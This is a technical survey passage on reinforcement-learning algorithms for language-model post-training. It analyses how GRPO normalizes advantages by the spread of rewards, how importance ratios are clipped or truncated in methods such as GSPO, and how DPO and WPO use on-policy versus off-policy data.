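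The results from 2025 and 2026 therefore conflict less with *Back to Basics* than they first appear to. Shrinkage and the running success rate reduce variance without adding bias, and the token-level baseline adds little benefit in large groups. Unlike a low $\lambda$, none of these methods replaces the final reward with a network's predictions.

Response length explains much of the size of the later gains. The score vectors of different tokens are uncorrelated under the policy, so $\mathbb{E}\lVert s\rVert^2$ is the sum of the tokens' expected squared norms. If tokens contribute equally, $\mathbb{E}\lVert s\rVert^2$ is 100 times as large for a response of 6,000 tokens as for one of 60, and the same error in the baseline adds 100 times as much variance.

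Besides length, the experiments differed in their starting models and their use of a KL penalty. Ahmadian and colleagues started from fine-tuned models and kept a KL penalty, which holds the policy near a starting point where gradients have fairly little noise. The token-level experiments started from base models and used no KL penalty, so nothing in the objective pulled the policy back after noisy updates had moved it in the wrong direction.

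## Dividing by the spread of rewards within a group

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. For response $i$ in a group of $G$, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac1G \sum_j (r_j - \bar r)^2}$$

Subtracting the mean gives the leave-one-out update up to a constant factor. The division has a larger effect because $\sigma$ differs from one group to the next. In pairwise form, the update for one prompt is

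$$\frac1G\sum_i A_i\, s_i = \frac{1}{G^2}\sum_{i<j} \frac{r_i - r_j}{\sigma}\,(s_i - s_j)$$

All pairs in a group share the same $\sigma$, so dividing by it does not change their relative weights. It does change the group's weight relative to the groups for other prompts in the batch, giving more weight to groups whose rewards are closer together.

### Reward scale

Multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies $\sigma$ by ten, so the advantages stay the same. Developers can therefore switch to a reward model with more spread-out scores and keep the same learning rate.

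But the scale carries information, because the Bradley-Terry loss ties the size of a reward gap to how often people prefer the better response. In a group of two, $\sigma$ is always half the gap, so the advantages are 1 and −1 whatever the gap is:

| Reward gap | Probability of preferring the better response | Pair coefficient with division | Without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.5005 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
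| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

GRPO pushes equally hard on a near coin toss and on a preference that almost everyone shares. Without the division, the second pair would have 5,000 times the weight of the first. On average, groups of two train the policy to outscore a second response as often as possible, by any margin, and a lead of 0.002 counts as a full win. (Implementations add a small constant to $\sigma$ to avoid dividing by zero, but it only helps when the gap is about as small as the constant.)

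Larger groups have the same problem in a milder form. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Dividing by $\sigma$ gives both groups advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. In the paper's experiment, subtracting the mean and multiplying by a fixed constant led to faster improvement and a higher peak reward than dividing by $\sigma$.

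The division can also cancel a setting that developers chose on purpose. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) gives correct answers a lower reward the longer they are, with a parameter $\alpha$ for the strength of the penalty. Suppose every response in a group is correct and the rewards spread evenly between $1-\alpha$ and 1. The standard deviation is then $\alpha/\sqrt{12}$, and the shortest response has an advantage of

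$$\frac{\alpha/2}{\alpha/\sqrt{12}} = \sqrt3$$

whatever $\alpha$ is. A tiny length penalty then pushes as hard as a large one. When the paper's experiment included the division, response length fell rapidly and accuracy fell with it.

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, argues that this invariance to scale protects GRPO from an unreliable checker. If a checker marks answers 1 or 0 and 10% of its marks are flipped, a right answer has an expected reward of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.8. Contrary to Hou's claim, dividing by $\sigma$ doesn't cancel this factor of 0.8, because each flipped mark is still a 0 or a 1. For a prompt that the policy answers correctly half the time, $\sigma$ is typically near 0.5 with or without the flips, so the expected update shrinks by a fifth. Adam can cancel a shrinkage that all prompts share,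 which may be why two runs with 10% of marks flipped kept 91% and 106% of the usual gain.

### The identity for right-or-wrong rewards

When every reward is 0 or 1, GRPO's update has a simple exact form, which Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, published in July. Suppose $k$ of the $G$ responses are right, with $k$ neither 0 nor $G$. The mean reward is $k/G$ and the standard deviation is

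$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

Substituting these into the formula for the advantage gives $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ for each right response and $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$ for each wrong one. Let $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ be the mean score vectors of the right and wrong responses. The $k$ right responses together contribute $k\sqrt{(G-k)/k}\;\bar s_+ = \sqrt{k(G-k)}\;\bar s_+$, and the wrong ones contribute $-\sqrt{k(G-k)}\;\bar s_-$. Dividing the total by $G$ gives

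$$\frac1G\sum_i A_i\, s_i = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$$

Without the division, the coefficient is $\sigma^2$. For groups of eight, the two versions compare as follows:

| Right responses | Coefficient with division, $\sigma$ | Without, $\sigma^2$ | Right–wrong pairs | Weight per pair with division | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 16 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.433 | 0.188 | 12 | 0.036 | 0.016 |
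| 1 or 7 | 0.331 | 0.109 | 7 | 0.047 | 0.016 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

Without the division, every right–wrong pair has the same weight, and an evenly split group counts for more only because it contains more such pairs. The division gives each pair a larger weight when right or wrong answers are rare. It raises the coefficient of a group with one right answer from 44% to 66% of that of an evenly split group. *When Right Meets Wrong* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2026) derives the same pair weight, $\sigma/(k(G-k))$, and shows that the pairwise form still holds under PPO-style clipping.

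Bay and Yearick describe $\sigma$ as the length of the update. That is true in their one-parameter example, where $\bar s_+ - \bar s_-$ always equals 1, but in a language model the length of this contrast varies. It tends to be long when only one response is right, because $\bar s_+$ is then a single score vector whose noise isn't averaged out. If the score vectors in a group are perpendicular and all have length $\ell$, GRPO's update has length $\ell/\sqrt G$ for every mixed group, because the squared advantages always sum to $G$. Under that assumption, dividing by $\sigma$ makes all mixed groups about equally noisy. Without the division, an evenly split group of eight would produce an update 1.5 times as long as a group of eight with one right answer.

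### Groups that all agree

If all the responses are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing, with or without the division. Bay and Yearick call such groups silent. When the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, the chance of a silent group is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

For a group of eight, this is under 1% at $p = 0.5$ and 66% at $p = 0.05$. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates from 64 attempts each by an eight-billion-parameter Llama model:

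| Group size | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent groups | 59% | 44% | 32% | 23% | 17% |

Drawing groups of eight from the recorded attempts gave 43%, close to the formula's 44%. The model solved 7.2% of the problems on every attempt and 4.0% on none, so under the formula these 11.2% are silent at any group size. DAPO discards silent groups and samples more prompts until it has enough mixed groups.

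Silent groups also explain why small groups give little weight to difficult prompts. As $G$ grows, the expected update for a prompt approaches $\nabla_\theta p/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, but with a finite group it is only a fraction of that limit. In Bay and Yearick's one-parameter model, a group of eight responses reaches 93% of the limit for a prompt solved half the time and 54% for one solved 5% of the time. Reaching 95% takes 11 responses for the first prompt and 69 for the second.

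### Continuous rewards

A learned reward model produces scores on a continuous scale, and only some of these results apply to it:

| Result | Does it hold for continuous rewards? |
|---|---|
| Shifting or rescaling a group's rewards leaves the advantages unchanged | Yes |
| Squared advantages sum to $G$ | Yes, unless all rewards are equal |
| The update is $\sigma$ times the right–wrong contrast | No, it needs exactly two reward values |
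| The silent-group formula and Big-Math percentages | No, exact ties are rare |
| The group sizes needed for 95% of the limit | No |

Dividing by $\sigma$ can distort the weights of groups far more when rewards are continuous. With right-or-wrong rewards and groups of eight, $\sigma$ is between 0.331 and 0.5 in every mixed group, so the division changes the relative weight of two groups by at most a factor of about 1.5. Continuous rewards can be arbitrarily close together, so this factor has no upper limit. A group of nearly equal responses, which would contribute nothing to the update under a right-or-wrong check, gets full-sized advantages under a reward model, even though the differences in reward may be mostly reward-model error.

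The weight on a pair also depends on which other responses the policy sampled. In Gaikwad's counterexample, two added responses reduce the margin between a pair with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6 from 2.0 to about 0.9. If both added responses had a reward of 0.8, the margin would instead rise to 2.83.

Gaikwad calls dividing by the spread of rewards more than a rescaling of the gradient. Within one group, it only rescales the gradient, but in a batch with several prompts, each group has its own factor, so the direction of the total update can change.

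### Difficulty bias or adaptive step size

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) objects to the division because it gives some questions more weight than others, which the paper calls a question-level difficulty bias. The paper's alternative, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), drops both the division by $\sigma$ and GRPO's division by response length.

The bias has an exact form for right-or-wrong rewards and large groups. Dr. GRPO maximizes the average success rate $p$, while GRPO maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, a result that Bay and Yearick credit to Thrampoulidis and colleagues. Its derivative is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so GRPO gives a small improvement in the success rate a weight of 2 at $p = 0.5$ and 4.6 at $p = 0.05$ or $0.95$.

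Extreme prompts still do not dominate training, because a change in the parameters typically moves $p$ less when $p$ is near 0 or 1. In the one-parameter model, the expected update in large groups is 0.5 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.22 at $p = 0.05$ with the division, compared with 0.25 and 0.05 without it. On Big-Math, prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90% would get 24.7% of the total update with the division and 13.9% without it. In a simulation with groups of eight, these shares were closer, at 17.0% and 14.3%, because so many of the extreme groups had identical rewards and contributed no update.

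The simulation trained one parameter for each of 6,000 prompts. The final average success rate on the hardest quarter of prompts was 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO. But GRPO's coefficient is at least twice Dr. GRPO's for every mixed group, so at equal learning rates some of that lead could come from taking larger steps. Separate parameters also prevent progress on one prompt from helping or hurting another, which can happen in a language model.

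*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defends the division as a way to adapt the step size. Curvature measures how quickly a gradient changes as the parameters move, and a sharply curved objective needs shorter steps. For a simplified policy, the paper proves that the curvature of a prompt's expected reward is at most a constant times $p(1-p)$, the variance of its rewards. Prompts that the policy solves about half the time can therefore have the sharpest curvature, and dividing by $\sigma$ shortens their steps relative to the others.

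The bound on GRPO's convergence is $C$ times the bound without the division, where $C$ is 2.5 times the average standard deviation of rewards over prompts and training steps. GRPO has the better guarantee when that average is below 0.4. The theorem assumes that each prompt has one right response, that the gradients of different prompts are perpendicular, and that the optimizer uses each prompt's exact gradient. The last assumption removes sampling noise, so the theorem supports the division as a way to get better step sizes but doesn't address its effect on gradient variance.

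Ge and colleagues tested the idea on GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They compared GRPO with two variants, one that divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch and one that does not divide at all. All three performed alike for the first 100 iterations. By iteration 300, GRPO led the version without division by about 3 percentage points in training accuracy on easy problems and 7 on hard ones, and the gap then narrowed. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of the training problems, the final results of the three versions differed by no more than the variation between random seeds.

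The best method in that last experiment was IS-GRPO, which samples prompts in proportion to the standard deviation of their rewards and then divides by that standard deviation. The two steps cancel on average, so the expected update points along the ordinary gradient of the success rate. IS-GRPO's lead is therefore evidence for spending fewer samples on solved prompts, not for GRPO's difficulty weighting.

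In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) raise the concern that right answers to hard prompts get too little credit, nearly the opposite of Dr. GRPO's concern. For mixed groups, which contain both right and wrong answers, they compare each advantage with the one that the policy's true success rate would give. If a prompt is solved 5% of the time, the mean reward of a mixed group of eight averages 0.149, almost three times the true rate. Subtracting this mean therefore makes the advantages too low on average.

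Yang and colleagues note that this bias disappears once silent groups are included. Averaging in their zero updates restores the expected gradient, up to the usual factor of $(G-1)/G$. The bias would affect training if an algorithm resampled the same prompt until it got a mixed group, which would give the 5% prompt three times its normal weight. Replacing silent groups with groups from other prompts mainly changes the overall scale of the batch.

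They also prove that dividing by $\sigma$ does not remove the bias. In a group of eight, a right answer's advantage is at most $\sqrt7 \approx 2.65$, but for the 5% prompt it would be 4.36 if calculated with the true mean and standard deviation. Their remedy tracks the policy's success rate over time and uses it to give hard prompts more weight. This improved GRPO and several variants on five mathematics benchmarks, which supports the extra weight whether or not the original advantages count as biased.

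### Groups of two

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, asked whether GRPO needs large groups. With two responses and right-or-wrong rewards, $\sigma$ is 0.5 if exactly one response is right and zero otherwise, so the division doubles every non-zero advantage. They proved that the expected advantage is proportional to the reward minus $p$, without the factor $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ that appears in large groups. A group of two therefore has no difficulty bias in Dr. GRPO's sense, and a comparison between groups of two and 16 changes the weighting of prompts as well as the number of responses.

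They trained on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and a subset of DAPO-Math. The table averages the accuracy of a single response over five benchmarks:

| Model and training data | Before training (%) | Groups of 2 (%) | Groups of 16 (%) | Hours, 2 vs 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, MATH | 18.1 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 2.1 vs 8.5 |
| Qwen 7B, MATH | 21.3 | 40.4 | 39.9 | 2.4 vs 9.3 |
| DS-1.5B, MATH | 33.3 | 42.2 | 43.8 | 7.1 vs 38.4 |
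| Qwen 1.5B, DAPO-Math | 18.1 | 33.9 | 35.9 | 2.1 vs 13.3 |
| Qwen 7B, DAPO-Math | 21.3 | 41.7 | 42.9 | 3.6 vs 17.7 |

The paper reports that groups of two kept 98.1% of the performance of groups of 16 with 12.5% of the responses and 21% of the training time. That percentage includes what the models could do before training. In the table, groups of two achieved about 94% of the improvement that groups of 16 did, ranging from 85% for DS-1.5B to slightly more than 100% for Qwen 7B on MATH. The loss is still small for such a large reduction in responses and training time, which fits the earlier result that spreading a fixed number of responses over more prompts often lowers variance.

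Smaller groups are more likely to have identical rewards, which give the policy nothing to learn from. For a prompt solved 5% of the time, this happens in 90% of groups of two, compared with 66% of groups of eight. Wu and colleagues also tried replacing these groups with new samples. In longer training on MATH, groups of two with this change outperformed groups of 16 and took less time.

They explain the result by linking GRPO to DPO, since both push the policy along contrast directions. Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, make the same connection for agents that use tools, and argue that training them with DPO takes fewer resources. The two methods share a direction for each pair but weight the pairs differently. DPO's weight shrinks as the policy's margin grows, while GRPO always gives a mixed group of two the same weight. GRPO slows down instead because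 a policy that nearly always answers correctly produces few mixed groups.

Subtracting the wrong response's gradient reduces variance by removing the offset that the two rewards share. Wu and colleagues also attribute the reduction to a positive correlation between the two responses' gradients, but this can't explain it for a fixed prompt. The policy samples the two responses independently, so their gradients are uncorrelated once one is known to be right and the other wrong, and subtracting one from the other adds their variances.

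All their experiments used right-or-wrong rewards, and they leave continuous rewards to future work. In groups of two scored by a learned reward model, a reward gap of 0.002 would count as much as a gap of 10, which is the problem described at the start of this section.

### Ablations

Experiments that compare ways of normalizing advantages do not agree on a winner:

| Source | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
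| *Magistral* (2025) | Training a reasoning model | No significant difference between dividing by the group's standard deviation, normalizing over a minibatch and not normalizing |
| *Part I* (2025) | Mathematical reasoning | Subtracting the group mean and dividing by the batch's standard deviation was more robust than dividing by the group's |
| *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) | Document retrieval | Subtracting the group mean without normalizing by either spread worked best |

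Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch scales every prompt by the same factor. This removes the dependence on the reward scale without changing the relative weights of groups, which makes it a natural compromise for learned rewards. The retrieval paper reports poor results with batch normalization, but its version also compared rewards across queries, so easy and difficult queries dominated the advantages. Those results therefore don't count against dividing by the batch standard deviation alone. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes other options, including standardizing each of several reward signals separately before adding them.

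Hou's October 2026 study of a one-billion-parameter OLMo model on GSM8K suggests that dividing by the spread of rewards matters little at small scale. After 80 training steps with groups of eight, four variants of GRPO had average accuracies between 49.7% and 53.7%, while two runs of the same variant differed by up to 1.8 points. Dr. GRPO scored highest, with 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, compared with 52.6% in one run of standard GRPO. That lead is too small to distinguish from chance, and it could also come from Dr. GRPO's change to how the loss treats response length.

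Other choices had larger effects in the same study. When Hou trained on responses from older copies of the policy, leaving out clipping lowered the score by 3.5 to 6.3 points. The prompt mattered most. Without worked examples, the untrained model answered 0.08% of questions correctly, so more than 99% of groups would have given no training signal. With three examples in the prompt, it answered 18.3% correctly, and about 80% of groups had both right and wrong answers.

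## Importance weights for responses sampled from another policy

The unbiasedness proofs for baselines and for the pairwise estimator assume that the responses come from the current policy. In practice, responses often come from an older copy of the policy or from a different model.

Generating text is slow, so developers usually sample a large batch of responses, split it into mini-batches and update the policy after each one, as Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*. Only the first mini-batch then comes from the current policy. Asynchronous systems let some machines generate text while others train, which avoids waiting for the longest responses but makes the data several updates old. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Stable Asynchrony* that such systems have run up to three times as fast. Even responses from the newest weights can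 be slightly off-policy, because the software that generates text and the software that computes gradients do their arithmetic differently and so give the same token different probabilities. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study this mismatch in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. DPO is the extreme case, because it often trains on a fixed dataset of responses from other models.

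### Restoring the expected update

Let $\mu$ be the policy that produced the responses. The importance ratio $w = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\mu(y \mid x)$ corrects for the difference:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[w\,r\,s] = \sum_y \mu(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\,r\,s = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r\,s]$$

If the old policy $\mu$ wrote a response half the time and the current policy writes it 80% of the time, the response gets a weight of 1.6. The correction works only if $\mu$ gives some probability to every response the current policy can produce. In a pair, each response needs its own weight, so the pairwise term becomes $\tfrac12 w_1 w_2 (r_1-r_2)(s_1-s_2)$, the form P3O uses.

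### Growth with length

The ratio for a response is the product of its tokens' ratios, and small differences compound. Suppose the token log-ratios are independent and normal with standard deviation $\tau$. The ratio must average 1 under $\mu$, which fixes their mean at $-\tau^2/2$. Over $T$ tokens, $\log w$ is then normal with mean $-T\tau^2/2$ and variance $T\tau^2$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[w^2] = e^{T\tau^2}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(w) = e^{T\tau^2}-1, \qquad \frac{N_{\text{eff}}}{N} \approx \frac{\mathbb{E}[w]^2}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]} = e^{-T\tau^2}$$

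With $\tau = 0.05$, a typical token's probability has changed by about 5%:

| Tokens per response | Variance of the ratio | Effective sample size, single responses | Effective sample size, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.28 | 78% | 61% |
| 500 | 2.5 | 29% | 8% |
| 2,000 | 147 | 0.7% | 0.005% |

A thousand stale responses of 2,000 tokens have an effective sample size of about seven. The KL divergence between the two policies at that length is only $T\tau^2/2 = 2.5$, so policies that look fairly close by this measure can still have importance ratios that vary too much to be useful.

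Real token log-ratios are neither independent nor normally distributed. Many tokens are nearly certain, and their probabilities hardly change, while a few change a lot. One update can also shift the probabilities of related tokens together. Positive correlation or heavier tails would make the variance grow faster. The percentages also describe the average over a very large batch. The weights in a small batch can appear to vary little just because it contains none of the rare responses with enormous ratios.

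### Clipped token ratios

PPO and GRPO avoid the product by giving each token its own ratio, $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})/\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. For a token with advantage $A$, they maximise

$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $\epsilon$ is often about 0.2. The variance of $\rho_t$ is 0.0025 in the example above, however long the response is. Clipping sets a token's gradient to zero once its ratio has moved past the limit in the direction that the advantage favours. It doesn't act in the other direction, so a token with a negative advantage that has become ten times as likely still gets a weight of 10.

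This method has two sources of bias. Clipping leaves out tokens whose probabilities have already changed a lot, and the token ratios correct too little. Each ratio adjusts for the next token's probability given the preceding text but not for the probability of that text, as Yu and colleagues note for the same kind of token-level correction. It also doesn't adjust for how the current policy would continue, although the reward depends on the whole response. *On the Theory and Practice of GRPO* (2025) replaces the token ratios with one ratio for the whole response, which makes the estimate unbiased but brings back the product of token ratios and its variance.

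### Sequence ratios in GSPO

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), from the Qwen team at Alibaba, uses one ratio per response but takes its $T$-th root:

$$w^{1/T} = \exp\Big(\frac1T\sum_t \log\rho_t\Big)$$

GSPO's ratio for a response is the geometric mean of its token ratios. A 500-token response that has become 20 times as likely gets a weight of $20^{1/500} \approx 1.006$. The ratios therefore have almost no variance, but they make almost no correction for the change in policy. Their small range explains why Zheng and colleagues clip them at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO.

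GSPO gives every token in a response the same weight, which avoids GRPO's unequal, fluctuating token weights. Zheng and colleagues show this difference by comparing the gradients, and it is a better reason to prefer GSPO than their argument that GRPO misapplies importance sampling. They object that each token ratio in GRPO rests on a single sample from its next-token distribution. But an importance-weighted estimate from one sample is already unbiased, and averaging over the batch reduces its noise. GSPO's ratio also rests on a single response.

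The developers tested GRPO and GSPO on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some parts of the network, called experts, for each token. After each update, about 10% of the experts activated for the same response changed, which made token ratios change abruptly. GRPO converged normally only when the developers reused the old choice of experts. GSPO did not need this and reached higher accuracy with the same amount of computation, even though it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO.

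The clipping may explain the improvement better than the reweighting does. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed the sequence ratios from a GSPO-style method, kept the clipping, and got mostly overlapping training curves. The ratios are always close to 1, so removing them should change little.

Length normalization can still be essential. In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, Ou, Han and colleagues (2025) found the plain sequence ratio practically unusable for diffusion language models, because the log-ratio grows with length and exponentiating it produces extreme weights. Training became stable once they divided the log-ratio by the length.

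### Truncated ratios

Truncated importance sampling keeps the ordinary ratio but caps it, replacing $w$ with $\min(w, C)$. Masking instead gives a weight of zero to any token or response whose ratio is outside a set range. Both methods underweight the responses that have gained the most probability. With the same idealized ratios, a cap of 8 on the whole response has these effects:

| Tokens per response | Effective sample size, uncapped | Effective sample size, capped | Average weight lost |
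|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 29% | 37% | 3% |
| 2,000 | 0.7% | 14% | 41% |

The cap does little harm for the shorter responses. For the longer ones, it makes the batch about 20 times as informative by this measure, but it discards two fifths of the weight, all from responses that are more likely under the current policy than under the one that sampled them.

Huang and colleagues found that a cap of 8 postponed collapse longer than the other clipping and masking methods they tried, but did not prevent it. When they trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with responses up to ten updates old, the effective sample size fell first. The KL divergence between the old and current policies then spiked, and reward and accuracy dropped sharply. *Beyond Precision* (2026) also reports that truncation and masking sometimes only prolong stable training.

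Huang and colleagues respond by multiplying the learning rate by the square root of the ratio of the effective sample size to its on-policy value. This shortens unreliable steps but doesn't make them more accurate. Scaling the loss instead would have little effect under Adam, which largely cancels changes in the loss's scale. They also use the off-policy version of the optimal baseline, which weights each response's reward by $w^2\lVert s\rVert^2$. On a tool-use task with responses up to two updates old, the combined method matched the best accuracy of synchronous training in about 42 hours instead of 105.

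A fixed cap on token ratios has another drawback: its bias falls mainly on uncertain tokens. If the training software gives a token probability $p$ and its log-odds exceed the generating software's by $\varepsilon$, Yu and colleagues show that the ratio is

$$k = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

For a disagreement with $e^\varepsilon = 3$, the ratio is 2 for a token with $p = 0.5$ but only 1.02 for one with $p = 0.99$, so a fixed cap of 1.5 affects only the first. Calibrated importance sampling instead uses the cap $1+\lambda(1-p)$. With $\lambda = 1$, the caps are 1.5 and 1.01, which halve the amount by which each ratio exceeds 1.

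On a mixture-of-experts model, rare large disagreements made the variance bound for exact correction more than 20 times the bound for no correction. Calibrated ratios gave the highest average score on five mathematics benchmarks for all three models tested. *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios* (2026) lists several other rules for clipping or masking, including one that removes the tokens with the largest squared log-ratios until the batch average is below a limit.

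### Sampling afresh

Developers can also avoid the ratios by generating new responses with the current policy. This removes the bias and the extra variance but costs computing time. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, measured how fresh the responses need to be. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO, without importance ratios, and varied how often the model that generated the pairs received the latest weights:

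| Generating model updated | Math500 (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| Every 100 steps | 58.9 | – |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| Every step | 58.7 | 83.1 |

The starting policy generated all the responses in the first row, so the low scores come from stale data rather than another model's style. Occasional updates recovered nearly all the benefit on these two benchmarks, which fits the earlier point that DPO's loss on each pair has the same minimum whichever model generated the responses. On Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge, however, updating every ten steps scored 43.0, compared with 50.4 for updating every step.

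### Weighted Preference Optimization

Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO) is meant to make a fixed dataset behave more like fresh samples from the current policy. In *WPO*, Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) imagine the current policy repeatedly generating pairs and discarding every pair not already in the dataset. Each remaining pair would then appear in proportion to $\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$. Multiplying the pair's DPO loss by that product would have the same effect.

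For long responses the product is tiny and varies enormously between pairs, so WPO uses an average per token:

$$a = v(y_w)\,v(y_l), \qquad v(y) = \exp\left(\frac1T\sum_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\sum_{u}\pi_\theta(u \mid x, y_{<t})^2}\right)$$

The sum over $u$, taken across the vocabulary, is the expected probability of a token sampled from the policy. Dividing by it keeps WPO from giving responses low weights just because the policy is uncertain about the prompt. Suppose the policy gives one token a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3 at every position. The denominator is then 0.58, so $v$ is 1.21 for a response containing only the likelier token and 0.52 for one containing only the other. For a long sampled response, $v$ is about 0.94. Training treats $a$ as a constant, so the update is the DPO update multiplied by $a$.

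Even without the length normalization, WPO's weight is not a true importance ratio because it is not divided by the responses' probability under the model that wrote them, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. WPO's correction is exact only if that model was equally likely to write every response. The same paper nevertheless found that WPO consistently improved on DPO.

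In the 2024 experiments on UltraFeedback, WPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 20.6% to 24.4% for a Mistral model and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama 3, averaged over five seeds. Without the denominator, the Mistral model reached only 22.0%. Weighting pairs only by the preferred response usually did worse than DPO, while weighting them only by the dispreferred response worked about as well as the full method, apparently because lowering the probability of responses the policy would never generate does little to improve it.

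Changing the data had a larger effect than changing the weights. Plain DPO reached 37.9% with Mistral when trained on a mixture of the model's own responses and GPT-4 Turbo's. GPT-4 Turbo also labelled those pairs, so fresh sampling alone may not explain the gain. Still, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that WPO doesn't close the gap to on-policy training.

### Tests of on-policy and off-policy pairs

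Fresh pairs are not always better. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, compared UltraFeedback's responses with the policy's own, using the same preference model to label both. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Model | Before training | One round, off-policy | One round, on-policy | Off-policy, then on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
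| Llama 3, 8B | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 40.6 |
| Zephyr, 7B | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 33.3 |
| Phi-2, 2.7B | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 4.9 |

Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages, in which a policy benefits first from varied responses and later from high-quality responses close to its own. Zephyr fits this account well, since its own responses helped most after a round of training on other models' responses. Phi-2 is weaker evidence because its scores barely changed. An importance ratio can't replace the first stage because it only reweights existing responses towards what the policy already writes, and a weak policy may need responses it would rarely produce. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) found that an equal mixture of on-policy and off-policy pairs beat other proportions.

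Repeated on-policy training also has risks. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop in which each round's policy supplies the next round's pairs and reference policy. With aggressive updates and mostly on-policy pairs, the policy can oscillate if preferences are cyclic (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), or collapse onto a few responses if the responses have a clear order. The main analysis concerns IPO, but the paper reports similar behaviour for DPO.

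### Control variates from an earlier policy

Importance ratios can also help reduce the variance of fresh samples. Stochastic variance-reduced policy gradient (SVRPG), which Papini, Binaghi and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Stochastic Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient*, saves a snapshot $\tilde\theta$ of the policy and estimates its gradient $\hat g(\tilde\theta)$ from a large batch. For the next several updates, it samples small batches of $B$ responses from the current policy and uses

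$$\hat g = \hat g(\tilde\theta) + \frac1B\sum_i\big[h(y_i;\theta) - \rho_i\,h(y_i;\tilde\theta)\big], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_{\tilde\theta}(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

where $h$ is one response's contribution to the gradient. The ratio makes the subtracted term average to the snapshot's gradient, so it cancels the first term in expectation. The estimate is therefore unbiased. This is a control variate, a noisy quantity with a known or well-estimated mean that one subtracts to remove shared noise. When the two policies are close, the terms in the brackets nearly cancel.

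In the toy example with rewards of 11 and 10, suppose A has a probability of 0.5 under the snapshot and 0.6 under the current policy. A REINFORCE gradient estimate from one sample has a variance of 26. With the snapshot's exact gradient, SVRPG reduces this to 0.045. Estimating that gradient from 100 responses adds 0.28, and the same error carries over to every update until the next snapshot. Subtracting the mean reward gives a variance of 0.01 without a snapshot, so SVRPG is worth the extra sampling only if it improves on a good baseline. Papini and colleagues found an improvement in a preliminary test that combined SVRPG with a baseline on a simulated running robot.

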